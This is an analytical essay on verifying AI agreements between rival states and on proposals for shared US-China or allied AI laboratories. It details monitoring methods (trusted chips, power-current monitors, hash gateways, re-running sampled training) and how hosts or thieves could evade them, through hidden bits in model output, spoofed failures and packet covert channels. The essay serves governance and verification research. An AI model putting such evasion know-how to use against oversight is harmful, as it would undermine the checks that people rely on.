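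Declaring who owns the chips is less sensitive than declaring what they were used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a list of data centres is of little direct use to a competitor, while a full account of what the chips did would contain the developer's most valuable property. They compare the list to the locations of nuclear bases, which the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to share with each other.

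### Weights leave slowly and ideas leave at once

Suppose the only link out of a shared site carries 1 megabit, or a million bits, per second. A 2-terabyte file of weights contains 2 trillion bytes of 8 bits each, so sending it would take about 185 days:

2,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000 = 16,000,000 seconds

A 10-kilobyte description of a method, which is a few pages of text, would take less than a tenth of a second:

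10,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.08 seconds

Making the link ten times slower would delay the theft of the weights by about five years, but the description would still get out in under a second. Limiting output therefore protects weights far better than ideas. It also gives guards time to notice the theft of weights, but only if someone tracks total output over months as well as the daily rate.

The site has to limit every route by which data can leave. Someone with unrestricted access could copy the weights to a storage device and walk out, so the site needs searches at the door as well as slow cables. It should also avoid serving the public, which would require a fast outgoing link. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a centre with 100,000 chips answering customers' questions could send out up to 40 gigabytes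 a second, enough to move 2 terabytes in 50 seconds. A joint laboratory that reports only test results can use a much slower link.

A guest may not need the model file to copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with one of OpenAI's models. The host can reduce the risk by limiting how many questions the guest may ask, but a thorough safety test needs many questions. The partners will have to agree on a limit, as they would for repeated measurements of a warhead.

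Ideas are harder to contain, partly because testing them can take little computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation which found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

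Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Knowing that a method works at full scale may therefore be worth more than the method itself, so a host should guard the results of its large experiments as closely as its code. It should also keep its best methods away from the shared site, because visitors will remember them.

### Protected areas inside chips

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Chip companies sell the technology as "confidential computing". A joint safety test might use it like this:

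1. Both sides read the test program in advance and agree on it.
2. The host encrypts its model and the guest encrypts its test questions, so that only the agreed program on a particular chip can unlock them.
3. The chip runs the test. The guest can't copy the model, and the host can't read the questions and train the model to pass.
4. The chip releases a short result with a digital signature, which shows that the agreed program produced it.

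The host must trust that the chip will not leak its model and that the program cannot reveal more than the agreed result. The guest must trust that the chip ran the program faithfully. Both must trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip. This is the main difficulty between rivals, because one side's industry may have designed it.

Friendlier partners already use the technology. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the software group OpenMined. But they doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own version of the technology and that of its competitor AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the hardware. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost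 $120 billion, whereas replacing a thousand at a shared site would cost only about $30 million.

Another problem is that the protected areas on AI chips do not yet work across several chips at once, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), while training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Ansari's sources on this point are older than NVIDIA's newest products, so the limit may no longer apply. Even if it doesn't, rivals would still have to decide whether they can trust the manufacturer.

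### Enclosures that show tampering

The partners can also lock the machines in tamper-evident enclosures, which reveal a break-in, or in tamper-proof ones, which are supposed to keep intruders out or make the contents useless. In some proposed designs, the enclosure would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip if somebody broke in.

Ansari argues that partners should aim for tamper-evident equipment, as the IAEA does, because fully protecting a machine from the state that holds it is unrealistic. Another reason to prefer such equipment is that a false alarm in a self-disabling machine could destroy expensive hardware, and the host might suspect the guest of setting it off deliberately.

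The host has to trust that an enclosure approved by the guest contains no hidden transmitter, so it will want to take apart a random sample. The guest has to trust that its inspectors would recognise a broken seal. Cameras can help both sides. As with a sealed centrifuge, though, the evidence of tampering may come too late. If inspectors come on Friday, a thief who opened a cabinet on Monday has had four days to copy the weights. Seals give the guest good evidence that a machine is still the one it approved, but they give the host much less protection for its model.

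Repairs make it harder to keep cabinets sealed. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training a model on 16,384 chips. Not every interruption requires someone to open a cabinet, but a large site would need technicians from both sides on duty and a rule that no replaced part leaves the building.

### Re-running a sample of the work

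If the two sides build a small separate cluster for the purpose, the guest can check, without seeing the model, the host's declaration that it trained a particular model on particular data.

During training, the host saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between saves. The guest picks some of these intervals at random. For each one, the checking cluster starts from the weights saved at the beginning, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the weights saved at the end. The guest learns only whether they match.

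This arrangement gives both sides unusually good grounds for trust. The guest has good reason to believe the answer because it supplies and operates the chips. The host controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, monitors what goes out and searches people when they leave, which should assure it that its model weights stay inside. The arrangement works like the information barriers used for warheads, except that the host never has to let the guest's machine near its main computers. Bribery could still defeat it, but Baker and colleagues note that the host already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

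Re-running has several technical problems. Because computers round numbers as they calculate, differences in the order of the steps can change the result slightly, so the comparison has to allow some deviation. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest host might invent records that pass a partial check, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this. The guest may need the same type of chip as the host to repeat the work, even if it distrusts that type. It could imitate the chip in software instead, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much.

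A successful re-run also shows only that the host did the work it declared. The host may have used the chips for other work too, so the guest needs some way to account for the rest of their time.

### Checking the power supply

One way to monitor a shared site without exposing models is to measure how much electricity the chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitor learned the current patterns of the permitted work (a language model reading prompts, generating answers or sitting idle) and raised an alarm whenever the current stopped matching them.

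The monitor needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest operation. Other researchers have trained their systems on labelled examples of forbidden work. Kimpson cites a test of one such system in which detection fell to 43% for one disguise it had not seen before.

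These are good results, but they come from one chip running a very small model, and Kimpson did not test a host that adjusts its disguise to the detector. If a thousand chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 114 an hour.

The method also depends on a complete, untampered recording of the permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alert the guest to a problem, but if someone has tampered with it, the monitor can miss hidden training. The guest therefore has to supervise the recording as closely as the later monitoring. The host should insist that a machine on the site analyses the current and reports only alarms, because the full record could reveal how the host's software works.

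### A gateway without a shared trusted processor

The 2026 gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues is meant to avoid the hardest problem with protected chips, finding a processor that both rivals trust. The gateway sits on the link between a data centre and the outside world. It records a fingerprint of everything that passes, so the host can't later change its account of the traffic.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The gateway handles traffic in five steps:

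1. Each side brings its own random number generator. Both generators commit to a number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the outcome.
2. A device called a warden cleans each packet, the small unit in which networks send data. Some parts of a packet's address label can hold almost any value and could carry a hidden message. The warden overwrites them, using the shared random numbers where it needs unpredictable values, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.
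3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. A processor that the guest trusts calculates a hash for each group of packets.
5. Only the hashes go to the guest. They pass through a timing device that the host controls, which stops the guest's processor from sending anything extra.

The two sides monitor each other's equipment through passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre and send an identical copy of the signal down a second path. The host uses its copy to confirm that the guest receives only correct hashes. The guest uses its own copy to confirm that the host's timing device has not changed the hashes. Each side has to trust its own processors and the physics of the splitter, but not the other side's chips.

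Later, the guest picks some hashes at random. For each one, the host sends the original data to a secure checking facility, which repeats the work and sees whether it gets the same hash. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The number of checks does not depend on the amount of traffic. This kind of sampling catches a host that cheats regularly, but it would almost certainly miss a single false record among billions. It could therefore miss a stolen idea, which might fit into one record, whereas stolen weights would fill a great many.

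For a centre with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the guest would keep 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The host would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data, on disks costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and expect better data management to reduce the storage cost greatly.

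Very short messages are also a risk for the host. If a hash covered only one word, the guest could hash every likely word and look for a match. Grouping more text under each hash makes guessing impractical.

Nobody has built the gateway. Its designers ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, some 2,500 times as much. They say that other engineers have already built wardens that work at full speed, and that stock exchanges use similar hardware to record trades. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. This is plausible for the separate parts, but the design's main claim, that rivals can combine them without trusting each other's processors, still needs a physical test by hostile experts.

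**What could still leak.** The largest remaining channel is the text that the AI model produces. If the checking facility has to tolerate small deviations when it repeats the work, the tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information in each token, which is a word or part of a word. For 200,000 chips working at full capacity, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

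At that rate, a thief could extract a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the thief controls every output. A joint laboratory with 1,000 such chips would leak at most 0.2 megabits a second, so extracting a 2-terabyte file would take about two and a half years. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published software in 2026 that does this for its model with little loss of speed.

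Faked equipment failures could leak about another 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, stealing a model's weights would take about 44 million years, but leaking a 10-kilobyte description of a method would take only 80 days.

The site also needs safeguards besides the gateway. The gateway makes it harder to send out the results of secret work, but it does not prevent the work itself or limit hidden messages coming in. Guards still have to make sure the building has no other exit for data. The gateway does not need a processor that both sides trust, but the facility that checks its hashes has to satisfy both.

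### What is usable now

No single safeguard covers every way to cheat, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They designed these for agreements that cover thousands of chips over several months, but most could also be used at a single shared site.

| Layer | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep signed records of their own work | Known weaknesses and untrusted manufacturers |
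| Network taps | Compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Compare power use with the declared work, alongside re-runs | Unsolved analysis problems, and the need for a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Reveal contradictions between staff accounts | People can lie |
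| National intelligence | Find evidence without the host's help | Other countries can't easily check it |

Each layer is meant to work largely independently. Suppose that two layers would each miss a violation one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, both would miss it only one time in 25:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

But a corrupt supplier could weaken several technical layers at once, which would make the real figure worse. A cheating host will also look for the violations that the layers detect least well, so a fourth check on declared training adds little if nobody is looking for undeclared work.

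The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large violation would probably involve many possible witnesses. This protection will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI organisations, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. But at a site shared by rivals, an auditor who understands the code well enough to spot a violation can also learn from it. Scher also suggests using an AI system that reads the code and reports only violations, which would reveal less. The guest would need proof that the system had read the right code and that nobody could fool it.

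Ansari rates 20 hardware-related measures and finds that on-site inspections, rough power monitoring and the records cloud companies already keep are usable today. Chips secure enough to resist a hostile state, counters that measure a chip's total work and proof of how a developer trained a model all need more research. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A shared site could skip most of those last 4 years because it needs only enough chips for itself.

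One idea that would suit a shared site is to let a large training run start only after every partner has approved it with a cryptographic key. Ansari considers this speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and the partners would have to agree on what happens when one of them does not respond. Two physical locks on the site's power supply could serve part of the same purpose.

Some of the missing tests have begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to break the safeguards and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, so the independent team's results will be better evidence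 than either company's description of its own work.

Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that hosts will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research advances a good deal. For a shared site in the near future, this points to modest joint work to which neither side brings its best weights. The partners can test a model of limited value on a small isolated cluster, with slow links, mixed teams of guards and re-runs of the important results.

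### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Some methods from nuclear arms control would work for AI chips, but the comparison is much weaker for the secrets on those chips. Amodo and others find arms control encouraging, including the joint measurement of two explosions in 1988. As in arms control, rivals can inspect random samples, seal equipment and look for large facilities. AI chips also resemble nuclear material in that only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

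Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The partners therefore have to constantly monitor every route by which data could leave the site. They can also keep the weights encrypted and guard the key, which makes a stolen copy useless until the thief gets the key as well.

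*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that monitored sites should remain controllable, because the authorities can cut the power if other checks fail. Cutting the power would stop a forbidden training run, but it would not bring back a model that somebody had already copied.

Nuclear scientists could remember secrets, as the British veterans of Los Alamos did, but they needed a plutonium industry to use what they knew. An AI researcher who remembers a new training method may need only a few chips to try it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Eight H100s would use about 8 kilowatts, far below that threshold. Using the method in a leading model would still take a data centre large enough for satellites to find, but only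 after the idea had left the shared site.

The last difference is speed. A warhead design may stay in service for decades, so inspectors can spend years developing a way to measure it. AI developers change their models, software and chips within months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing power used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that continues, a device that takes four years to design and approve will face training runs about 256 times as large as those its designers had in mind:

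2⁸ = 256

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

The partners can deal with part of this by agreeing on a procedure instead of the technical details. For example, Kimpson's monitor compares a chip's current with a recording of permitted work, which may go out of date when the host changes its software. The agreement could require a new supervised recording after each change, and require the affected machines to stay off until both sides accept it.

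## Proposals for AI laboratories shared by rivals

Most proposals for shared AI laboratories go well beyond a small isolated cluster for testing models of limited value. Some would have the United States and China build the world's most capable models together. The nearest precedent is a 1946 proposal by American officials to give one international body control of all dangerous nuclear work.

### The plan for an Atomic Development Authority

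Early in 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, had to work out how the world could control atomic energy. It took advice from a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did much to shape the board's ideas. The result became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

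The consultants thought that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check would not be enough. Each country would still own uranium mines and reactors, and would want to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. An inspector who only watched other people's work would struggle to recognise a new way of cheating. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant capable of making bomb material and do its own research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes.

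A government could still send soldiers into an Authority plant on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread the plants among many countries, so that seizing one would give a government only a modest lead and warn everyone else. Supporters of a shared enrichment plant with Iran make a similar argument today.

The United States would have had to give the Authority nearly everything it knew. The report suggested doing this in stages, beginning with the theory other governments needed in order to judge the plan. The United States would share how to build and run the plants only when the Authority was ready to use that knowledge.

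Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then settle the controls.

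Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and managers while only the United States had bombs. The Soviet government also expected America's friends to outvote it on the Authority. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check whether others were arming. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the talks got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

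Acheson disliked Baruch's additions, and some people blamed them for the failure. But even a milder plan would have asked Stalin to abandon a bomb programme already under way, so it would probably have failed too.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an international monopoly on advanced AI research would face some of the same obstacles. The leading country would have to share its models before it could be sure its rival had no secret project. The rival would have to open its data centres while still behind. The consultants' reply about seizure is also weaker for AI, because a partner could copy a model without sending soldiers or giving warning.

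### Sharing only the safety research

The least ambitious proposals leave companies and national programmes to build advanced models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests an AI Safety Project, a large international laboratory that would look for ways to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would have its own computers and engineers and get access to models through agreements with the companies that make them.

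The American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups would probably start the project, because they already worry about the most serious risks. Membership would widen later so that other countries would recognise and use the results. China would therefore probably join late, if at all. Ho and colleagues do not choose a site. They want the laboratory to publish its safety findings. Member states could jointly own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions.

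The paper acknowledges that a researcher with access to a model might copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers or work out how its developer built it. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would have had to grant such access, and they expected the negotiations to be difficult. To limit leaks, the paper proposes restricting membership, keeping groups of researchers from seeing each other's information, and reviewing work internally before it goes further.

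How much access a researcher needs depends on the work. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack can question it through a controlled connection, without access to the weights. Studying a model's internals requires the weights, but an older model, whose theft would matter less, may be enough. This is a sensible compromise, but a method that works on an old model may fail on a new one, so the laboratory would have to ask the developer to try the method privately on the new model and report the result.

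Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems, so they suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. That would keep expertise inside the companies, but researchers would carry knowledge between the two jobs every week. Rivals would probably do better with long secondments, after which a researcher returns to less sensitive work for a while.

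Bucknall and colleagues discuss a simpler proposal, an international research cluster. States that want to study AI safety would jointly buy and maintain the computers, since some experiments need more computing power than universities can afford. The members could also use the cluster to test equipment that researchers have proposed for verifying AI agreements. Nobody has settled who would join or where the cluster would be located.

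The cluster is the most promising of these designs for rivals because it is useful even if neither side brings a secret model. The partners could work on public models and try to break each other's safeguards. They could learn from a failure without either side losing its best technology.

Governments might be able to spread AI safety knowledge without a shared laboratory, but scientists from rival states would have better grounds for trusting a method they had developed and tested together. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people. A country that solved the problem alone would therefore have good reason to publish the solution, much as the United States shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. However, a rival may suspect that a published method contains a flaw or leaves out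 something important. Rendall and colleagues think collaboration on safety methods could succeed even if more ambitious plans fail.

### One international project for the most capable models

People often call an international project to build advanced models a "CERN for AI". According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the attraction is sharing costs. Particle accelerators became too expensive for a single university, then for a small country, so European governments shared the cost. He estimated that the largest training run of 2030 could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Pooling money makes sense if costs rise that far and companies will not pay. But companies expect to profit from these models, so lack of money may never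 force governments to share.

International projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that the ITER fusion reactor is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. A late fusion reactor is mainly a waste of money, but an AI project that fell years behind would lose its purpose because members would go back to their own programmes.

Ho and colleagues call their version a Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly develop advanced AI, or buy access to it, and distribute it to countries that could not afford their own. A more ambitious form would require countries to accept safety rules before using the technology. Members could also use their models to repair weaknesses in power grids and other vital systems before anyone exploited them. One precedent is the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

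The Collaborative exists to spread the most useful models, which may also be the most dangerous. Ho and colleagues want tight limits on where the weights can go, and suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. That rule might work for a group of friendly countries, but it would not work between the United States and China because each would accuse the other of planning military uses.

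*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, comes closest to the plan of 1946. It proposes a highly secure consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Members would share the benefits and ban the same work everywhere else, but narrower AI could still be developed.

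A worldwide ban would partly protect the consortium's ideas, because a law-abiding company that learned one could not use it. It would also make the ideas more valuable to a state willing to cheat, since that state would have no legal competitors. The proposal does not address how to persuade governments to accept such a ban, the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

### A merged American and Chinese company

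In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose the deepest sharing between the two countries, by merging one of the best American AI companies with one of the best Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They suggest calling the merged company "OpenSeek".

Their argument begins with the danger of a race to build advanced AI. If the winner could gain complete military dominance, a country that was losing might attack before its rival finished. Agreeing to do without the technology would be safer, but both countries would lose new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Building fewer missiles, by contrast, frees money for other uses.

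Sharing looks more promising because a model is a file. The leader can give its rival a copy and keep the original, which closes the gap between them at once. But a promise to share is hard to believe, since either country could hand over a weaker model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want both countries to put their effort into making one shared laboratory the best in the world. As long as the laboratory stayed the best, each government would know that it had the most advanced AI available.

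The laboratory would offer the highest pay and the most computing power to attract researchers, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. It would train one basic model, then adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would divide the computing power for running the models about equally. A country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies, so it would gain little from having the same model.

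Goldstein and Salib treat leakage between the two countries as a benefit. Researchers in Silicon Valley pick up ideas from competitors at parties. Their employers dislike this, but the same gossip would help two rivals that want to advance together. This reasoning holds for knowledge that both sides have agreed to share, but it leaves out theft by third states and criminals, who would find the best work of two countries in one organisation. The proposal also does not name a site. An equal division of computing power would probably put half the chips in each country, so that neither could cut the other off, and guards would then have to protect the models in both.

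Microsoft Research Asia, a joint venture that Bill Gates set up in Beijing in 1998, offers some evidence that mixing researchers produces more ideas. Bucknall and colleagues credit a team there with introducing deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. American firms gained talent and a place in the Chinese market from such ventures, and the Chinese technology industry benefited significantly. But Microsoft was running an ordinary research laboratory when governments paid little attention to AI, so its success is weaker evidence about whether two governments would bring their most valuable models into one building.

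A merged company would not remove the fear of a secret project. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power, puts 80 into the shared laboratory and secretly keeps 20. The laboratory has 160 units, eight times as much as either secret project. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a secret project starting from nothing would match the laboratory's work after about 22 months:

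24 × log₁₀ 8 ≈ 22 months

That delay is less reassuring because the secret project would not have to start from nothing. If each government received a copy of the shared model, it could use its hidden chips to improve that copy and would soon be slightly ahead. Researchers would also bring the newest methods home. A joint laboratory would therefore not replace verification, because it would work only if inspectors also checked how chips outside it were being used.

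The laboratory would limit how much a state could gain by cheating. A hidden project with an eighth of the laboratory's computing power might get ahead on a few abilities, but the laboratory would probably catch up quickly. The two governments would also know far more about each other's work, because their own people would be doing it together.

The last part of the case is safety. Goldstein and Salib expect competing countries to spend less on keeping AI under control, because each fears that caution will make it fall behind. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy, but they doubt that a real race has begun. They think China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials have done the most to spread the idea that it is. If they are right, an expensive merger may be premature,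 and both governments could achieve more by not provoking a race.

### Belfield's case for an allied project

Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project as "neither feasible nor desirable". He argues that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could include rivals because they were mainly scientific and had few military uses. In his view, advanced AI may be a vital strategic asset, and admitting a rival would create an unacceptable risk of espionage and model theft.

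He prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The members might include Britain, several EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with chip makers and AI developers. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies paid different shares and received different amounts of technology and work. The American government would probably make the main decisions, because it could be outvoted under majority rule and a unanimity rule could block every decision. He admits that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

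Belfield compares three ways to build advanced AI in the West: private companies, a purely national project and the allied partnership. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse. It comes second for security, because a national project can control its staff more strictly, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to the debate. He does not compare the three with a joint project with China.

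The site would be in the United States, with American security. The partnership would start with one training run, then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. Users in member countries could send questions to the model over a controlled connection, or licensed organisations could receive the weights and run the model under inspection. Belfield compares this second option with sending low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations, although taking inventory would not reveal whether a model had been copied.

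Strict security would change how researchers work. At many secret government sites, staff must be citizens, have no close relatives in hostile countries, and ask permission before travelling to conferences. They leave their phones outside and work in rooms without windows. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and make recruitment harder.

The same vetting rules would make a joint American and Chinese laboratory almost impossible to run in the usual way. A citizenship test by either country would exclude the other's researchers, and most people would have family in one country or the other. The partners would have to replace vetting with strict limits on what each person could see and take away. They could do that when testing a finished model, but hardly when training one together.

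An allied project can leak too. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a spy who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Each additional member adds staff, contractors and buildings that spies could target, and an allied project's models would be more valuable than those at a shared safety laboratory.

Belfield thinks the partnership could give China some reassurance without giving it any models. To satisfy its members, the partnership would have to tell them when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. It could share some of this information with China, along with edited risk assessments and test results, and might eventually accept inspections. A surprise attack would also be harder to prepare if allies and companies had to agree to it.

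Goldstein and Salib's argument about preventive attack is a serious objection to this plan. The partnership would keep China behind by denying it the best chips, and Belfield accepts that China could see this as a threat to its security. Chinese leaders would learn from inspections what the allies were building, but seeing clearly that a rival's lead was growing may alarm them more. They would want a share of the benefits as well as information.

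Belfield has the stronger argument about leakage, since two rivals that train a model together will both learn nearly everything about it. Goldstein and Salib answer that this shared knowledge is the purpose of the project. Their disagreement is therefore less about security measures than about whether a rival with an equally good model is more or less dangerous than one that fears falling permanently behind. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect spies to take a state's models anyway, in which case the state would lose less by sharing them.

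### Limiting the project or stopping the work

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests giving an international project a monopoly on large training runs aimed at especially dangerous abilities, rather than control over all advanced AI. The main such ability is doing AI research and designing chips. Once AI could do all of this work itself, progress might become so fast that a small lead became decisive. The project would also control models that could help create catastrophic technologies such as engineered diseases.

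Companies could keep building models for cancer screening, education or forecasting. Governments would use grants, prizes or promises to buy to encourage models that help people cope with rapid change. Some models could be useful even if a rival had them. For example, a model that finds agreements that benefit both sides works better if both sides have one.

There are two ways to enforce the limit. Companies could be required to ask permission before every very large training run, or the law could ban the dangerous abilities and leave companies to comply. Requiring permission is more restrictive, but relying on the ban is riskier. Only a few companies could afford such runs, so the project could test their models during training and place its own supervisors among their staff. Forethought thinks the rule could work without a precise definition, just as the law punishes fraud without listing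 every form of it.

A reader commenting on the proposal questions whether anyone could clearly separate AI that does AI research from other AI. The doubt is reasonable because, as Rendall and colleagues note, programmers who build AI already rely heavily on coding models. A model that writes good software for a bank can probably write it for an AI laboratory too. Forethought itself warns that somebody could give a permitted model forbidden abilities with a little extra training. It describes the proposal as work in progress and accepts that these problems may be too difficult to solve.

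A narrower monopoly would let rivals bring fewer secrets to the shared site, and most companies could keep their own methods. But the remaining secrets would be worth more, because a partner that copied a model able to do AI research could use it to build many others. The supervisors, like any resident auditors, could also learn from the work they checked.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, propose stopping the work instead of sharing it. In 2025 they published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have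 the political will for this.

A halt would avoid the hardest problems of a shared laboratory, because neither side would have to show the other its best model. But inspectors would still enter data centres and could learn about the chips and what they were used for. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods would probably let people develop superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. The agreement would then have delayed superintelligence, and the delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to solve the safety problems, perhaps together.

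### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Purpose | Who gets access | Safeguards against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project, from Ho and colleagues | Make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse | Selected researchers, through agreements with companies | Limited membership, separated information, older models for the most intrusive work |
| Research cluster, from Bucknall and colleagues | Provide shared computers for safety experiments | Researchers from the participating states | Verification equipment on the cluster, which can run public models |
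| Frontier AI Collaborative, from Ho and colleagues | Develop or buy advanced AI and spread its benefits | Members, possibly on condition that they accept safety rules | Restrictions on moving weights, exclusion of states with non-peaceful aims |
| Multinational AGI Consortium, from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | Be the only developer of the most advanced AI | Member states share the benefits | A highly secure organisation and a ban on the work elsewhere |
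| OpenSeek, from Goldstein and Salib | Keep the United States and China level | Both countries, each with its own version | None between the partners, who are meant to learn from each other |
| Allied partnership, from Belfield | Build advanced AI without China | Allies and companies, with American control | American site and guards, vetted staff, controlled connections |
| Limited monopoly, from Forethought | Control only the most dangerous abilities | The project for dangerous models, companies for the rest | Audits and supervisors, which detect forbidden work better than copying |

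The safeguards in the table are mostly outlines. The proposals limited to safety research are the most specific because they can match each kind of research to the access it needs. Proposals to train new models jointly depend on trusting the staff, and rivals have the least reason for confidence there.

### What the two governments have agreed

According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research. The two governments cooperate much less. Their leaders first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and officials held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

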